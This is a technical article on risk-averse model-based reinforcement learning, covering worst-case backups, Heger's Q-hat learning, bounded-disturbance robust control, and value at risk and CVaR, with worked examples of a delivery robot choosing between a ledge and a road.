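# Risk-averse policy learning with learned dynamics models: optimising the worst case or a percentile of predicted outcomes

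## Planning inside a learned model, and why the average outcome can mislead

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. A model-based agent also learns to predict the results of its actions, and it uses those predictions to work out much of its behaviour without acting in the real environment. Most such agents rank their options by the average predicted outcome. Risk-averse agents use a more pessimistic measure, such as the worst outcome that the predictions allow or the average of the outcomes below a low percentile. They are usually proposed for robots, self-driving cars and medicine, where a single bad outcome can outweigh many good ones.

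### States, rewards and values

The standard formal description of the problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, a transition distribution p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action contain all the available information about the next state, so the agent does not need to remember earlier states and actions. For a walking robot, the state might be the angles and speeds of the joints, the action might be a set of motor torques, and the reward might be the distance covered in one time step.

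A policy π is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Following a policy yields a stream of rewards, and the return is their discounted sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no end, and it makes earlier rewards count for more. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, an agent that reaches a reward of 1 after 15 steps gets a return of 0.86, and one that needs 17 steps gets 0.84.

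Because the environment may be random, the same policy can produce a different return on every run. The value function V^π(s) reduces this spread to one number, the average return from state s onwards, but the MDP does not require using the average. Two policies can have the same value even if one produces that return on every run and the other produces either very high or very low returns.

The average does have a great convenience, which is that it breaks down step by step. A return equals the immediate reward plus γ times the return from the next state. Taking averages on both sides, and letting the agent choose the best action in each state, gives the Bellman equation:

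V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ]

Here E V(s′) is the average value of the next state, weighted by the probabilities p(s′ | s, a). Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent can choose between two actions, neither with any immediate reward. The first is a gamble that leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 otherwise. The second always leads to a state worth 8. The bracket comes to 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for the gamble and 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 for the safe action, so the agent gambles and the current state is worth 8.1. Calculating a state's value this way is called a backup. In a finite MDP, repeatedly backing up every state converges on the correct values from any initial guess at V. Much of risk-averse reinforcement learning replaces the E with something else.

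### The model-based learning loop

A backup needs the transition distribution, and an agent in an unfamiliar environment does not have it. Model-free methods do without, and estimate values or adjust the policy directly from real experience. Model-based methods estimate the distribution from data. The result is a learned dynamics model, or world model, which Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, define in its narrow sense as a learned transition function coupled with a reward predictor. Learning then runs in a loop:

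1. The agent acts in the real environment and records each transition: state, action, reward, next state.
2. A training procedure fits the model to all the transitions recorded so far.
3. The agent improves its policy on rollouts, the sequences of states and actions that the model generates when the policy runs inside it.
4. The agent takes the improved policy back to the real environment, records new transitions, and returns to step 2.

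Data collection and model fitting are repeated because an untrained agent visits different states from a competent one. A model fitted only to the first batch of data must extrapolate to the states that a better policy reaches. New data from the better policy covers those states.

Step 3 comes in two forms. In background planning, the agent trains a policy on rollouts as if they were real experience. In decision-time planning, or model predictive control, the agent searches through possible action sequences at every time step, executes the first action of the best one, and observes the result. The search is slow, but the agent can switch to a new reward function without retraining.

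Planning inside a learned model is attractive because it saves real experience. Recorded transitions improve the model, which can then generate as many rollouts as computing time allows, including action sequences the agent has never tried. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore calls the learned model a "data amplifier". Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, measured the saving on half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. Their model-based method needed 8 times fewer samples than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy Optimization, two standard model-free algorithms.

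Robotics researchers now do the same with models that generate video. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, began with a robot policy that had learned by imitation and succeeded in 40.5% of attempts on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks. They allowed each training method 2,500 trajectories per group of ten tasks. Reinforcement learning directly on those trajectories raised success to 44.6%, while fitting a video model to them and training inside it raised success to 69.5%. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, since the direct method was of a kind that needs very large amounts of fresh data. But training inside the model also raised success on a physical Franka arm, from 51.1% to 80.0%, over three tasks with 30 trials each.

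### Two kinds of uncertainty

A network that predicts a single next state cannot represent chance at all. Networks for dynamics models therefore usually output a probability distribution. For continuous quantities such as position and speed, the common choice is a Gaussian: given s and a, the network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ². Training minimises the negative log-probability of the next states that really occurred, which in one dimension, up to constants, is

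(μ − s′)² / σ² + log σ²

The first term penalises errors in the mean, and penalises them more when the predicted variance is small. The second term penalises large variances, so the network can't lower its loss by making every variance huge. For discrete outcomes, the network instead outputs a categorical distribution, which gives each possible outcome a probability. A single model can output both kinds of distribution. For example, the video game model in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) outputs a mixture of Gaussians for a compressed version of the next image, along with the probability that the player dies.

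A variance learned in this way measures aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness of the environment itself. It leaves out epistemic uncertainty, the ignorance about the environment that more data would reduce. Tossing a coin known to be fair involves only the first kind, while a bent coin adds the second, because its bias is unknown until somebody has tossed it often enough. The distinction matters most where data are missing. Chua and colleagues warn that the predicted variance takes arbitrary values on inputs unlike the training data, so a network can output a narrow distribution for a situation it has no information about.

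Their remedy, PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), trains an ensemble of five Gaussian networks, each on its own random resample of the recorded transitions. The networks converge on similar predictions where data are plentiful, but tend to disagree where sparse data do little to constrain them. Their disagreement therefore serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

The two quantities can then be calculated separately. Suppose two networks predict a robot's speed. If both give a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, the average variance within the networks is 1 (aleatoric) and the variance between their means is 0 (epistemic), so all the predicted uncertainty comes from chance. If one gives a mean of 1 and the other a mean of 5, each with a variance of 0.1, the aleatoric part is 0.1 and the epistemic part is 4. Both networks predict a narrow range of speeds, but the ranges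 are so far apart that at least one network must be badly wrong. To make the same split over a whole rollout, PETS simulates 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and assigns each particle to one network throughout.

To choose each action, PETS draws candidate action sequences at random, simulates each with the particles, and scores it. It then draws new candidates close to the best scorers, and after several rounds it executes the first action of the best sequence. On four simulated control tasks, it matched the final performance of Proximal Policy Optimization in fewer than 100 trials. Chua and colleagues also tested simpler models, and the results support their design. Probabilistic ensembles did best on every task except the easiest, followed by single probabilistic networks and deterministic ensembles, and a single deterministic network did worst.

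PETS represents both kinds of uncertainty but penalises neither, because it scores each action sequence by its average predicted reward across the particles. A sequence can still get the highest score if 19 particles do very well and one ends in disaster.

### When the model is right and the average hides a disaster

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) gives the example of a doctor choosing a treatment plan. An aggressive plan has the best outcome for most patients but harms a minority, while a milder plan does slightly less well for the majority and harms nobody. To use invented numbers, suppose the aggressive plan has a value of 100 for 95% of patients and −200 for the other 5%, and the milder plan has a value of 80 for everyone. The aggressive plan averages 95 − 10 = 85, so a planner using the Bellman equation selects it. The two averages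 would be equal only if the value for the harmed minority fell to −300.

The model's probabilities in this example are exactly right, so more data would not change the decision. Whether the decision is a mistake depends on the goal. The average is a sensible target for a policy that runs thousands of times, if gains in some runs can offset losses in others, and Rigter accepts that it suffices for most applications. It is a poor target when each run matters on its own, as it does for each patient.

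A designer can discourage bad outcomes while still optimising the average by giving those outcomes lower rewards, if the designer can identify them beforehand and knows how much to penalise each one. This works less well when the concern is a low total reward that builds up over many individually harmless steps, because a reward that depends only on the current state and action contains no record of how the episode has gone so far.

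### When the model is wrong and the optimiser finds the error

Maximising an average goes wrong in another way when the average comes from an inaccurate model. A policy can then score well by relying on the model's errors, which is known as model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as occurring when the model assigns policy A a higher average return than policy B, but B has the higher return in the real environment. The paper also proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies.

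Optimisation makes such reversals likely even if the model is unbiased. If a thousand policies would each actually earn 100, and the model misjudges each by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10, the best-looking policy will have a predicted return of about 132. The extra 32 is all error. A learning algorithm repeats this selection many times, and while it trains inside the model it receives no real outcomes that could correct the errors.

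Ha and Schmidhuber ran into the problem with their video game, in which the player must dodge fireballs and scores one point per time step survived, up to 2,100. They trained an agent entirely inside a model fitted to recordings of random play. The agent discovered a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all during some rollouts, and that extinguished fireballs as they began to form. The real monsters had no such weakness. Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the "temperature", a setting that controls how much randomness goes into each sampled prediction, and obtained these average scores:

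| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so at the lowest temperature the agent was no better than random there, despite its nearly perfect record in the model. More noise made the trick unreliable and pushed the agent towards dodging that also worked in the real game, until at 1.30 the added noise did more harm than good. Scores inside the model fall steadily as the temperature rises, so identifying 1.15 as the best setting requires testing in the real game.

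The errors that policies exploit tend to occur where data are scarce. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, give the example of an agent that passes through maze walls because its model wrongly allows it, and they locate the danger in regions of high epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble can often flag such regions. The damage varies widely. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), predicted and actual returns stayed close when the task was to swing up a jointed pendulum, probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. Several robot policies in *PlayWorld* (2026) partly collapsed into actions that made sense only inside a video model, yet often still worked on the real robot. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues show a video model that generates a successful grasp where the real gripper fails, and *HaWMPO* (2026) treats the exploitation of such errors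 as a central obstacle to training robots this way.

### Three choices

More data would shrink the errors that the game-playing agent exploited, but it would not help the patients whom the aggressive treatment harms. A designer who stops optimising the average outcome therefore has to decide whether to be pessimistic about bad luck in a known environment, ignorance about the environment, or both. A policy can be cautious about only one of these. As Rigter points out, a policy with the best average return under the worst plausible model is cautious about ignorance but neutral towards luck.

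The designer also has to choose a statistic to replace the average. Maximising the minimum outcome requires only a list of possible outcomes, not their probabilities, but it can worsen performance in almost every case to improve one very unlikely case. Measures based on a low percentile use the probabilities and let the designer adjust the degree of caution.

In a small Markov decision process (MDP), a program can replace the expectation in the Bellman equation with a risk measure and compute the backup exactly for every state. With neural networks and continuous states, it has to estimate the bad outcomes from a limited number of rollouts or train a second network to search for them. Either approximation can miss an important bad outcome.

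## The worst case over every outcome the model allows

The most cautious change to the Bellman equation replaces the average over next states with a minimum. The minimum ranges over the support of the transition distribution: the set of next states to which p(s′ | s, a) gives non-zero probability, or non-zero density if the state is continuous. The resulting update is the worst-case backup:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min over s′ in the support of V(s′)

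Here Q(s, a) is the worst-case value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, and V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) among the available actions. In the earlier example with γ = 0.9, the gamble could end in a state worth 0, so its value drops from 8.1 to 0.9 × 0 = 0. The safe action keeps its value of 7.2, so the agent chooses it, and would do so even if the gamble succeeded 999 times in 1,000.

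### Why the minimum keeps a Bellman equation

The minimum of a total return can be computed step by step, as the average can, because the smallest of several minima is the minimum of everything. Most other statistics can't be computed this way. Suppose an action leads either to state A, from which the remaining return can be 3 or 7, or to state B, from which it can be 5 or 6. The lowest of the four returns is 3. Taking the minimum within each state first gives 3 and 5, and the lower of those is also 3. Repeated backups therefore find the lowest return along any path. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which calls the problem Worst Path RL, likewise states that the backed-up value of a policy equals the minimum cumulative reward the policy can collect.

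The agent also doesn't need to remember how an episode has gone so far, so a policy that depends only on the current state is enough. Rewards already collected add the same constant to every possible final return, and the lowest value of c + x is c plus the lowest value of x. An agent that has lost 50 and an agent that has gained 50 will therefore rank their actions identically if they are in the same state. Discounting doesn't change this, since it multiplies all the remaining returns by the same positive number.

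The backups converge for the same reason as ordinary backups. If every V(s′) is wrong by at most some amount, the minimum is wrong by at most that amount too, and multiplying by γ shrinks the error. With γ = 0.9, an initial error of 100 falls below 1 after 44 rounds. When a neural network stores the values, some error always remains. *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* (Heger, 1996) takes the analysis of how much such errors reduce performance in average-case problems and extends it to worst-case problems.

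### Heger's Q̂-learning

Heger (1994) introduced the criterion to reinforcement learning in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, using costs. Minimising the largest possible cost is called the "minimax" criterion, and with rewards it becomes maximising the smallest possible return. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces Heger's motivating example using rewards. One policy has an average return of 311 + 2γ and another has 310 + 2γ, so an agent that maximises average return picks the first. That policy's average is higher by 1, but it can return as little as 44 + 2γ, which is 266 less than the second policy's minimum, because the second never returns less than its average.

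Besides methods for a known model, Heger offered a model-free algorithm, Q̂-learning (pronounced "Q-hat"). It adapts Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a). After each real transition, Q-learning moves the relevant entry a fraction of the way towards a target, r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′), so that over many visits the entry approaches the average of the targets. Q̂-learning makes a different update:

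Q̂(s, a) ← min [ Q̂(s, a), r + γ max over a′ of Q̂(s′, a′) ]

The new target replaces the stored estimate only if it is lower. The algorithm needs no learning rate and no counts, because an outcome has the same effect whether it occurs once or a thousand times. The estimates can only fall, so they must start at or above the true worst-case values. They reach those values only if the bad outcomes occur during learning.

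Q̂-learning can't recover from an estimate that is mistakenly low, because its estimates never rise. Suppose an action reliably earns 10 and ends the episode, and a faulty sensor once records −1000. Under Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate drops from 10 to −91, and after 50 more normal outcomes it is back to about 9.5. Under Q̂-learning it stays at −1000. If no better action is available in that state, the error can spread to the states leading to it. The algorithm also can't respond to a real improvement, such as a repaired railing. The Q̂ table doesn't contain the information needed to undo the error, but with a model-based agent, a designer who finds the faulty record can delete it, refit the model and recompute the values.

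In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) called the worst-case criterion "typically too restrictive" and softened the update by reweighting the temporal difference, which is the gap between the target and the current estimate. Their rule gives more weight to negative differences and less to positive ones, to a degree the designer sets. At the most cautious setting, upward corrections nearly vanish and the rule approaches Heger's. At any less cautious setting, the effect of a fluke outcome on the estimate eventually fades.

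### A ledge and a road

The minimum has convenient properties, but it ignores how likely each possible outcome is. Coraluppi and Marcus note in *Risk-Sensitive, Minimax, and Mixed Risk-Neutral/Minimax Control of Markov Decision Processes* that, under the minimax objective, all that matters about a trajectory's probability is whether it is zero.

Suppose a delivery robot can reach its destination by a ledge or by a road. The ledge gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.99 and −100, for a fall, with probability 0.01. The road gives 6 with probability 0.9 and 4, for a delay, with probability 0.1. The ledge has the higher average reward, at 9.9 − 1 = 8.9 compared with 5.4 + 0.4 = 5.8 for the road. But the worst outcome is −100 on the ledge and 4 on the road, so optimising the worst case means choosing the road. That choice looks sensible if nobody can afford to replace the robot.

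Now add a one-in-a-million chance that a lorry destroys the robot and its cargo on the road, for −1000:

| Route | Average | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 8.9 | −100 |
| Road | 5.8 | 4 |
| Road with a one-in-a-million accident | 5.799 | −1000 |

The road's average outcome drops by only about 0.001, but its worst outcome drops from 4 to −1000, so the worst-case agent now takes the ledge. Over a million trips, the ledge would produce about 10,000 falls, with outcomes totalling about −1,000,000, while the road would produce about one accident, with an outcome of −1000. The agent would still choose the ledge if the probability of a fall rose from 0.01 to 0.999, because −100 is better than −1000.

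The lorry example depends on the model including the accident on one route but not the other. In most real environments, an equally bad event is possible on every route. If a lorry could also hit the robot on its way to the ledge, both routes would have a worst outcome of −1000 and the criterion would rank them equally. This is worse than excessive caution, because the agent can then choose an action that is usually dangerous over one that is almost always safe. The choice also depends on which remote possibilities the model gives a probability of exactly zero, a decision that would hardly affect an average.

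### When the model rules nothing out

Neural network models settle that question badly. A Gaussian density is positive at every real number, however far from the mean. If a dynamics model outputs a Gaussian over the whole state, its support is the entire state space, for every state and every action. The minimum in the backup is then the lowest value that any state has, V_min, and the backup reduces to

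Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ V_min

The second term is the same for all actions, so the agent picks the one with the largest immediate reward. The rule is intended to be as cautious as possible, but it makes the agent ignore the later consequences of its actions. If values have no lower limit, every action scores minus infinity and the agent can't choose between them.

Models with discrete outcomes usually have the same problem. Softmax and sigmoid functions, which turn a network's raw scores into probabilities, can return very small numbers but never exactly zero. For example, if Ha and Schmidhuber's video game model always gives the player some chance of dying, the worst case is immediate death whatever the player does, so dodging a fireball has the same worst-case value as walking into it.

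Zanon and Gros (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC*, face the same problem with safety constraints. They require a controller to satisfy conditions such as avoiding collisions in every state within the support, which they note is possible only if the support is bounded. A designer who wants to use the worst case therefore has to bound the support, and can do so in several ways.

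The simplest way to bound the outcomes is to truncate each Gaussian at, say, three standard deviations from its mean and take the minimum over what remains. In one dimension this interval contains 99.73% of the probability, but over a rollout of 100 steps the chance that at least one step falls outside it is about 24%, or about 93% if the state has ten independent dimensions. A wider cut-off lowers these figures but includes less likely outcomes, so the choice of cut-off sets the degree of caution. The interval also depends on the predicted standard deviation, which is unreliable far from the training data.

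Control engineers more often assume bounded disturbances. The next state is a nominal prediction plus an unknown disturbance w, and w can take any value inside a fixed set W but none outside it:

s′ = f(s, a) + w, with w in W

The designer chooses W, the set of disturbances to plan for, from knowledge of the system, such as the strongest wind in which a drone will fly. Robust model predictive control then accepts only plans that satisfy the safety constraints for every sequence of disturbances in W.

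The planner can't feasibly check every sequence of disturbances, so it relies on feedback to keep the errors small. Suppose a disturbance can push a vehicle at most 0.1 metres off its planned position in one time step, and a feedback rule removes half of the existing error at each step. An error that starts at no more than 0.2 metres shrinks to at most 0.1, and the next disturbance adds at most 0.1, so the error never exceeds 0.2. If there is a wall at 1 metre, the planner keeps the planned position below 0.8 metres, and the real vehicle can't hit the wall as long as the disturbances stay in W. Zanon and Gros use a linear model in this way. They treat any nonlinearity in the real system as part of the disturbance, which makes the calculation manageable but enlarges W and makes the controller more conservative than necessary. They apply the worst case only to the constraints, and the controller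 optimises ordinary performance within them.

If nobody knows W, the designer can estimate a set from data. In Zanon and Gros's method, a learning algorithm tunes the shape of the set of predicted next states, together with the rest of the controller, to improve performance. Each update can trim the set where it is needlessly large but must keep every recorded transition inside it. Like Q̂-learning, the method is vulnerable to faulty sensor readings, because one such reading will enlarge the set for as long as it stays in the data.

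### Why samples cannot reveal the support

A set that covers every past transition may still miss future ones. Zanon and Gros call this a fundamental limitation: without added assumptions about the system, no finite amount of data can establish with certainty that a set smaller than the whole state space contains every possible next state. They therefore speak of safety with probability η, where η is the probability, given the data, that the estimated set is large enough, which they say is difficult to compute in general.

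If the robot makes 100 trips along the ledge, the chance that it never falls is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 300 trips it is still about 5%. In general, an agent needs roughly 3/p samples for a 95% chance of seeing an outcome of probability p at least once. For the lorry, that is about three million trips.

When the data contain no fall, the estimated minimum for the ledge is 10. The estimated minimum for the road is almost certainly 4, since delays are common enough to appear in the data. A worst-case agent that considers only outcomes seen in the data then chooses the ledge, as an ordinary agent would, so optimising the worst case does not protect it. In the other 63% of cases, it has seen a fall and avoids the ledge permanently. Its behaviour therefore depends heavily on whether one rare event happened to occur during data collection.

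The estimated minimum is also either correct or too optimistic, because the lowest of a set of accurately recorded outcomes can't be lower than the lowest possible outcome. An estimated average can be too high or too low, depending on whether bad outcomes were under- or over-represented in the sample. The estimated minimum is most optimistic for the actions with the least data. With ten trips, the chance of missing the fall is about 90%, so an agent that compares observed minima will tend to favour the options it has tested least.

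Choosing among many options makes this worse. If there were 20 ledges, all equally dangerous and each with 100 recorded trips, the chance that at least one had no recorded accidents would be over 99.9%. The agent would pick one of those ledges and treat it as perfectly safe. The same selection effect causes model exploitation when an agent optimises the average predicted outcome.

Sampling from a learned model can also miss rare outcomes, even when the model is right. If the model gives the fall its correct probability of 0.01 and the planner simulates 20 rollouts, it will miss the fall about 82% of the time. More rollouts reduce this error and require only computing time, whereas more real trips put the robot at risk. But drawing more samples doesn't fix a worst-case planner with a Gaussian model, because the sampled minimum keeps decreasing as the number of rollouts grows, which makes that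 number another hidden setting for the degree of caution.

### Gaskett's cliff

An agent that optimises the worst case can perform badly even when it knows the dangers. In 2003, Gaskett tested Q̂-learning on a stochastic cliff world, a small simulated environment where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff and its moves have partly random results. The agent acted greedily, always taking the action with the highest current estimate. García and Fernández report that it was extremely pessimistic, which did more harm than good, and that it failed to reach the goal.

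This result is unsurprising given the backup. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, a fall has a reward of −100, and γ is 0.9. Wandering at a safe distance forever then has a value of −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. If every route to the goal passes a spot where a gust could push the agent over the edge, the worst-case value of approaching the goal is far below −10. The agent therefore stays away, even if the gust has a probability of one in a million.

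This kind of paralysis can occur without a cliff. Suppose a robot's wheels slip with probability 0.1 at each attempted step, leaving it where it was. In the worst case they slip every time and the robot never moves. Twenty slips in a row have a probability of only 10⁻²⁰, but the worst case includes any possible path, so trying to move towards the goal has no higher worst-case value than standing still. One small grid is weak evidence about worst-case methods in general, but the same problem will arise wherever progress depends on chance at many successive steps.

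Gaskett proposed a compromise called β-pessimistic Q-learning. Its target is

r + γ [ (1 − β) max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) + β min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

With β = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes the learned value of an action as its value if, at each future step, the agent takes the worst available action with some probability. García and Fernández write that with β = 0.5 the agent was about as pessimistic as under Q̂-learning but did reach the goal in some cases.

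García and Fernández present β = 1 as equivalent to the minimax algorithm, but Heger's algorithm takes the minimum over the results of chance, whereas Gaskett's rule takes it over the agent's own later choices. An agent walking along a cliff can always choose to step off, so Gaskett's rule penalises the walk even when there is no wind and the agent will never step off. This may explain why even a β of 0.5 produced so much pessimism.

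### A floor under the worst case

Coraluppi and Marcus used the worst case as a constraint instead of maximising it. Their mixed objective, restated for rewards, is to find the policy with the highest average return among those whose worst-case return is no lower than a chosen floor. The floor can't be higher than the highest worst-case return of any policy, or no policy would qualify.

A floor of −50 rules out the original ledge, so the robot takes the road. With a floor of −100, both routes qualify, and the robot takes the ledge because it has the better average. The mixed objective also breaks ties. If all routes have a worst outcome of −1000, the plain worst-case criterion ranks them equally, but the mixed objective with a floor of −1000 chooses the one with the best average.

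The drawback is that the policy has to keep track of the rewards collected so far. Suppose the floor on a trip's undiscounted total reward is −100, and before reaching the fork the robot loses either nothing or 60 through bad luck. If it has lost nothing, it can take the ledge, since the worst possible total is −100. If it has lost 60, a fall would bring the total to −160, so it has to take the road. The fork is the same state in both cases, but the correct actions differ. Adding the running total to the state lets the policy depend only on the current state again, but creates many more states to plan for.

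Coraluppi and Marcus compared their objective with an older way of moving between the average and the worst case. The exponential criterion scores a policy by −(1/θ) log E exp(−θG), where G is the return and θ sets the degree of caution. For small θ this is approximately the average minus θ/2 times the variance. As θ grows, it approaches the worst case. One might expect intermediate settings to give sensible compromises between the two, but their counterexample, converted here to rewards, has three actions:

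| Action | Possible returns | Average | Worst | Exponential score at θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or −2, equally likely | −1.00 | −2.00 | −1.050 |
| 2 | −0.01 (1%), −1.01 (98%), −2.01 (1%) | −1.01 | −2.01 | −1.011 |
| 3 | −1.02 for certain | −1.02 | −1.02 | −1.020 |

At θ = 0.1 the exponential criterion selects action 2, which is worse than action 1 both on average and in the worst case. The mixed objective never selects action 2, because any floor that admits action 2 also admits action 1, which has the better average. Lowering the floor can only improve the average, so a designer who adjusts it knows which way the results will move. Someone who cares about the spread of outcomes could still defend action 2, which returns about −1 nearly every time. The counterexample therefore counts against the exponential criterion only if the average and the worst case are all that matter.

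The mixed objective doesn't help in the lorry example. Any floor above −1000 excludes the road because of a one-in-a-million event, and with a floor of −1000 both routes are allowed and the objective selects the ledge. The objective uses probabilities only to choose among policies that meet the floor. It also requires knowing the support, which is difficult to obtain.

Heger had already suggested taking probabilities into account. As García and Fernández describe it, his "α-value" of the return disregards outcomes so bad that they occur with a probability below α. Setting α = 0.001 excludes the lorry but not the fall from the ledge. The worst remaining outcomes are then 4 for the road and −100 for the ledge, so the robot takes the road.

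## Replacing the worst outcome with a percentile

Heger's α-value is close to a measure from finance called value at risk (VaR). For a return X and a risk level α between 0 and 1, VaR is the highest level that X falls below with probability at most α:

VaR_α(X) = the largest z such that P(X < z) ≤ α

If a policy has a VaR of 10 at α = 0.05, at least 95% of its runs return 10 or more. VaR gives no information about how bad the remaining runs are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does, because it is the average of the worst α fraction of outcomes. Equivalently, it is the average of the VaRs at all levels up to α:

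CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_β(X) dβ

### The ledge and the road again

If we ignore the lorry for now, the ledge returns 10, or −100 in the 1% of trips with a fall, and the road returns 6, or 4 in the 10% of trips with a delay. At α = 0.05 the ledge has a VaR of 10, because its return is below 10 only 1% of the time. The road has a VaR of 4. A robot that maximises VaR therefore takes the ledge, and would still do so if a fall returned −1,000,000.

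To calculate CVaR, line up the outcomes from worst to best and average the first 5%. On the ledge these are all the falls, which make up 1%, and enough successful crossings to fill the other 4%:

(0.01 × (−100) + 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = −12

On the road the worst 5% are all delays, so the CVaR is 4, and a robot that maximises CVaR takes the road.

Many texts define CVaR as the average of X given that X is at or below its VaR. Petrik (2023), in *Safe RL*, a tutorial, warns that this is wrong for discrete outcomes. The ledge shows how wrong it can be. Its VaR is 10 and every outcome is at or below 10, so the faulty definition gives the ordinary average, 8.9, instead of −12. A formula that works for all distributions is

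CVaR_α(X) = max over z of [ z − (1/α) E max(z − X, 0) ]

Here z is a target and max(z − X, 0) is the shortfall below it. The VaR is always a best choice of z. For the ledge, z = 10 gives a shortfall of 110 with probability 0.01, so the average shortfall is 1.1. The result is 10 − 1.1/0.05 = −12, as before.

The risk level sets the degree of caution:

| α | CVaR of the ledge | CVaR of the road |
|---|---|---|
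| 0.01 | −100 | 4 |
| 0.05 | −12 | 4 |
| 0.10 | −1 | 4 |
| 0.225 | 5.11 | 5.11 |
| 0.50 | 7.8 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 8.9 | 5.8 |

At α = 1 the worst fraction includes every outcome, so CVaR is the average. As α approaches 0, CVaR approaches the worst case, and on the ledge it is −100 once α is at most the probability of a fall. For α of at least 0.1, the ledge has a CVaR of 10 − 1.1/α and the road has 6 − 0.2/α. These are equal at α = 0.225, and above that the robot chooses the ledge. There is no mathematical reason to prefer 0.2 to 0.25, so the designer has to decide how much a fall matters.

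CVaR also avoids two problems with the minimum. If the lorry returns to the example, the road's CVaR at α = 0.05 drops only from 4 to about 3.98, and the robot would switch to the ledge only if the accident's penalty were about 800,000 or more. A Gaussian prediction has no worst case, but it does have a CVaR, which at α = 0.05 is the mean minus about 2.06 standard deviations.

VaR shares these two advantages, but it ignores the tail and is awkward to optimise. Petrik gives the example of dividing money between two stocks under three equally likely market conditions. One stock returns 1, 1 and 0, and the other returns 0, −2 and 2. At α = 0.4, the VaR of a portfolio is the middle of its three possible returns. As the share of the first stock rises from zero, the VaR rises to 0.67 at a share of two thirds, falls to 0.4 at four fifths, and then rises to 1 when all the money is in the first stock.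 An optimiser that makes small improvements can get stuck at 0.67. CVaR avoids this problem because it is a concave function of the portfolio, so any local maximum is also a global maximum.

### A worst case over reweighted probabilities

CVaR can also be written as a worst case over probabilities rather than outcomes. Averaging the worst α fraction of outcomes is the same as taking the expected value after multiplying the probability of each outcome in the tail by 1/α, the probability of each outcome above it by 0, and the probability of an outcome on the boundary by a factor between the two. For the ledge at α = 0.05, the probability of a fall rises twentyfold to 0.2, which leaves 0.8 for success, so the CVaR is 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 10 = −12.

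No other multipliers under the same cap give a lower average. The worst outcomes are already at the cap, so any change would move probability from lower outcomes to higher ones. Therefore

CVaR_α(X) = min over ξ of Σ ξᵢ pᵢ xᵢ, where 0 ≤ ξᵢ ≤ 1/α and Σ ξᵢ pᵢ = 1

This is the dual form of CVaR. It also follows from the formula with the target z. For any z and any permitted multipliers,

Σ ξᵢ pᵢ xᵢ = z − Σ ξᵢ pᵢ (z − xᵢ) ≥ z − (1/α) E max(z − X, 0)

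The inequality holds because dropping the negative terms and raising every multiplier to 1/α cannot decrease the amount subtracted from z. Every reweighted average is therefore at least as high as every value of the target formula, and the two are equal when z is the VaR and the multipliers are those described above.

The dual form shows that CVaR also protects against some errors in the model. If the true probability of a fall were 0.2 instead of 0.01, the ledge's true average would be −12, which is the CVaR that the robot calculated. More generally, the true average cannot be lower than the model's CVaR as long as no outcome is more than 1/α times as likely as the model predicts.

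However, the guarantee doesn't cover outcomes to which the model assigns zero probability. Every distribution in the set also assigns them zero, since twenty times zero is zero. If the model was fitted to trips without a fall and gives falls zero probability, the ledge has a CVaR of 10 at every risk level. A probability of 10⁻¹² is hardly better, because multiplying it by 20 leaves it negligible. Lowering α makes the robot more careful about dangers already in the model, but can't add a missing one.

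### One percentile per step or one per episode

With a sequence of decisions, the designer has to choose what to apply CVaR to. Iterated CVaR, which some papers call nested CVaR, puts it inside the Bellman equation in place of the average:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ CVaR_α V(s′) ]

In the earlier example with γ = 0.9, the gamble led to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise to one worth 0. At α = 0.5 the CVaR of the next state's value is 0.4 × 10 / 0.5 = 8, so the gamble is worth 7.2, the same as the safe action. The agent gambles only if α is above 0.5. Ruszczyński's *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) develops the theory for a broad class of such measures, deriving the Bellman equations and methods for solving them. The best policy needs no memory, and other researchers have proved bounds on the regret of learning it.

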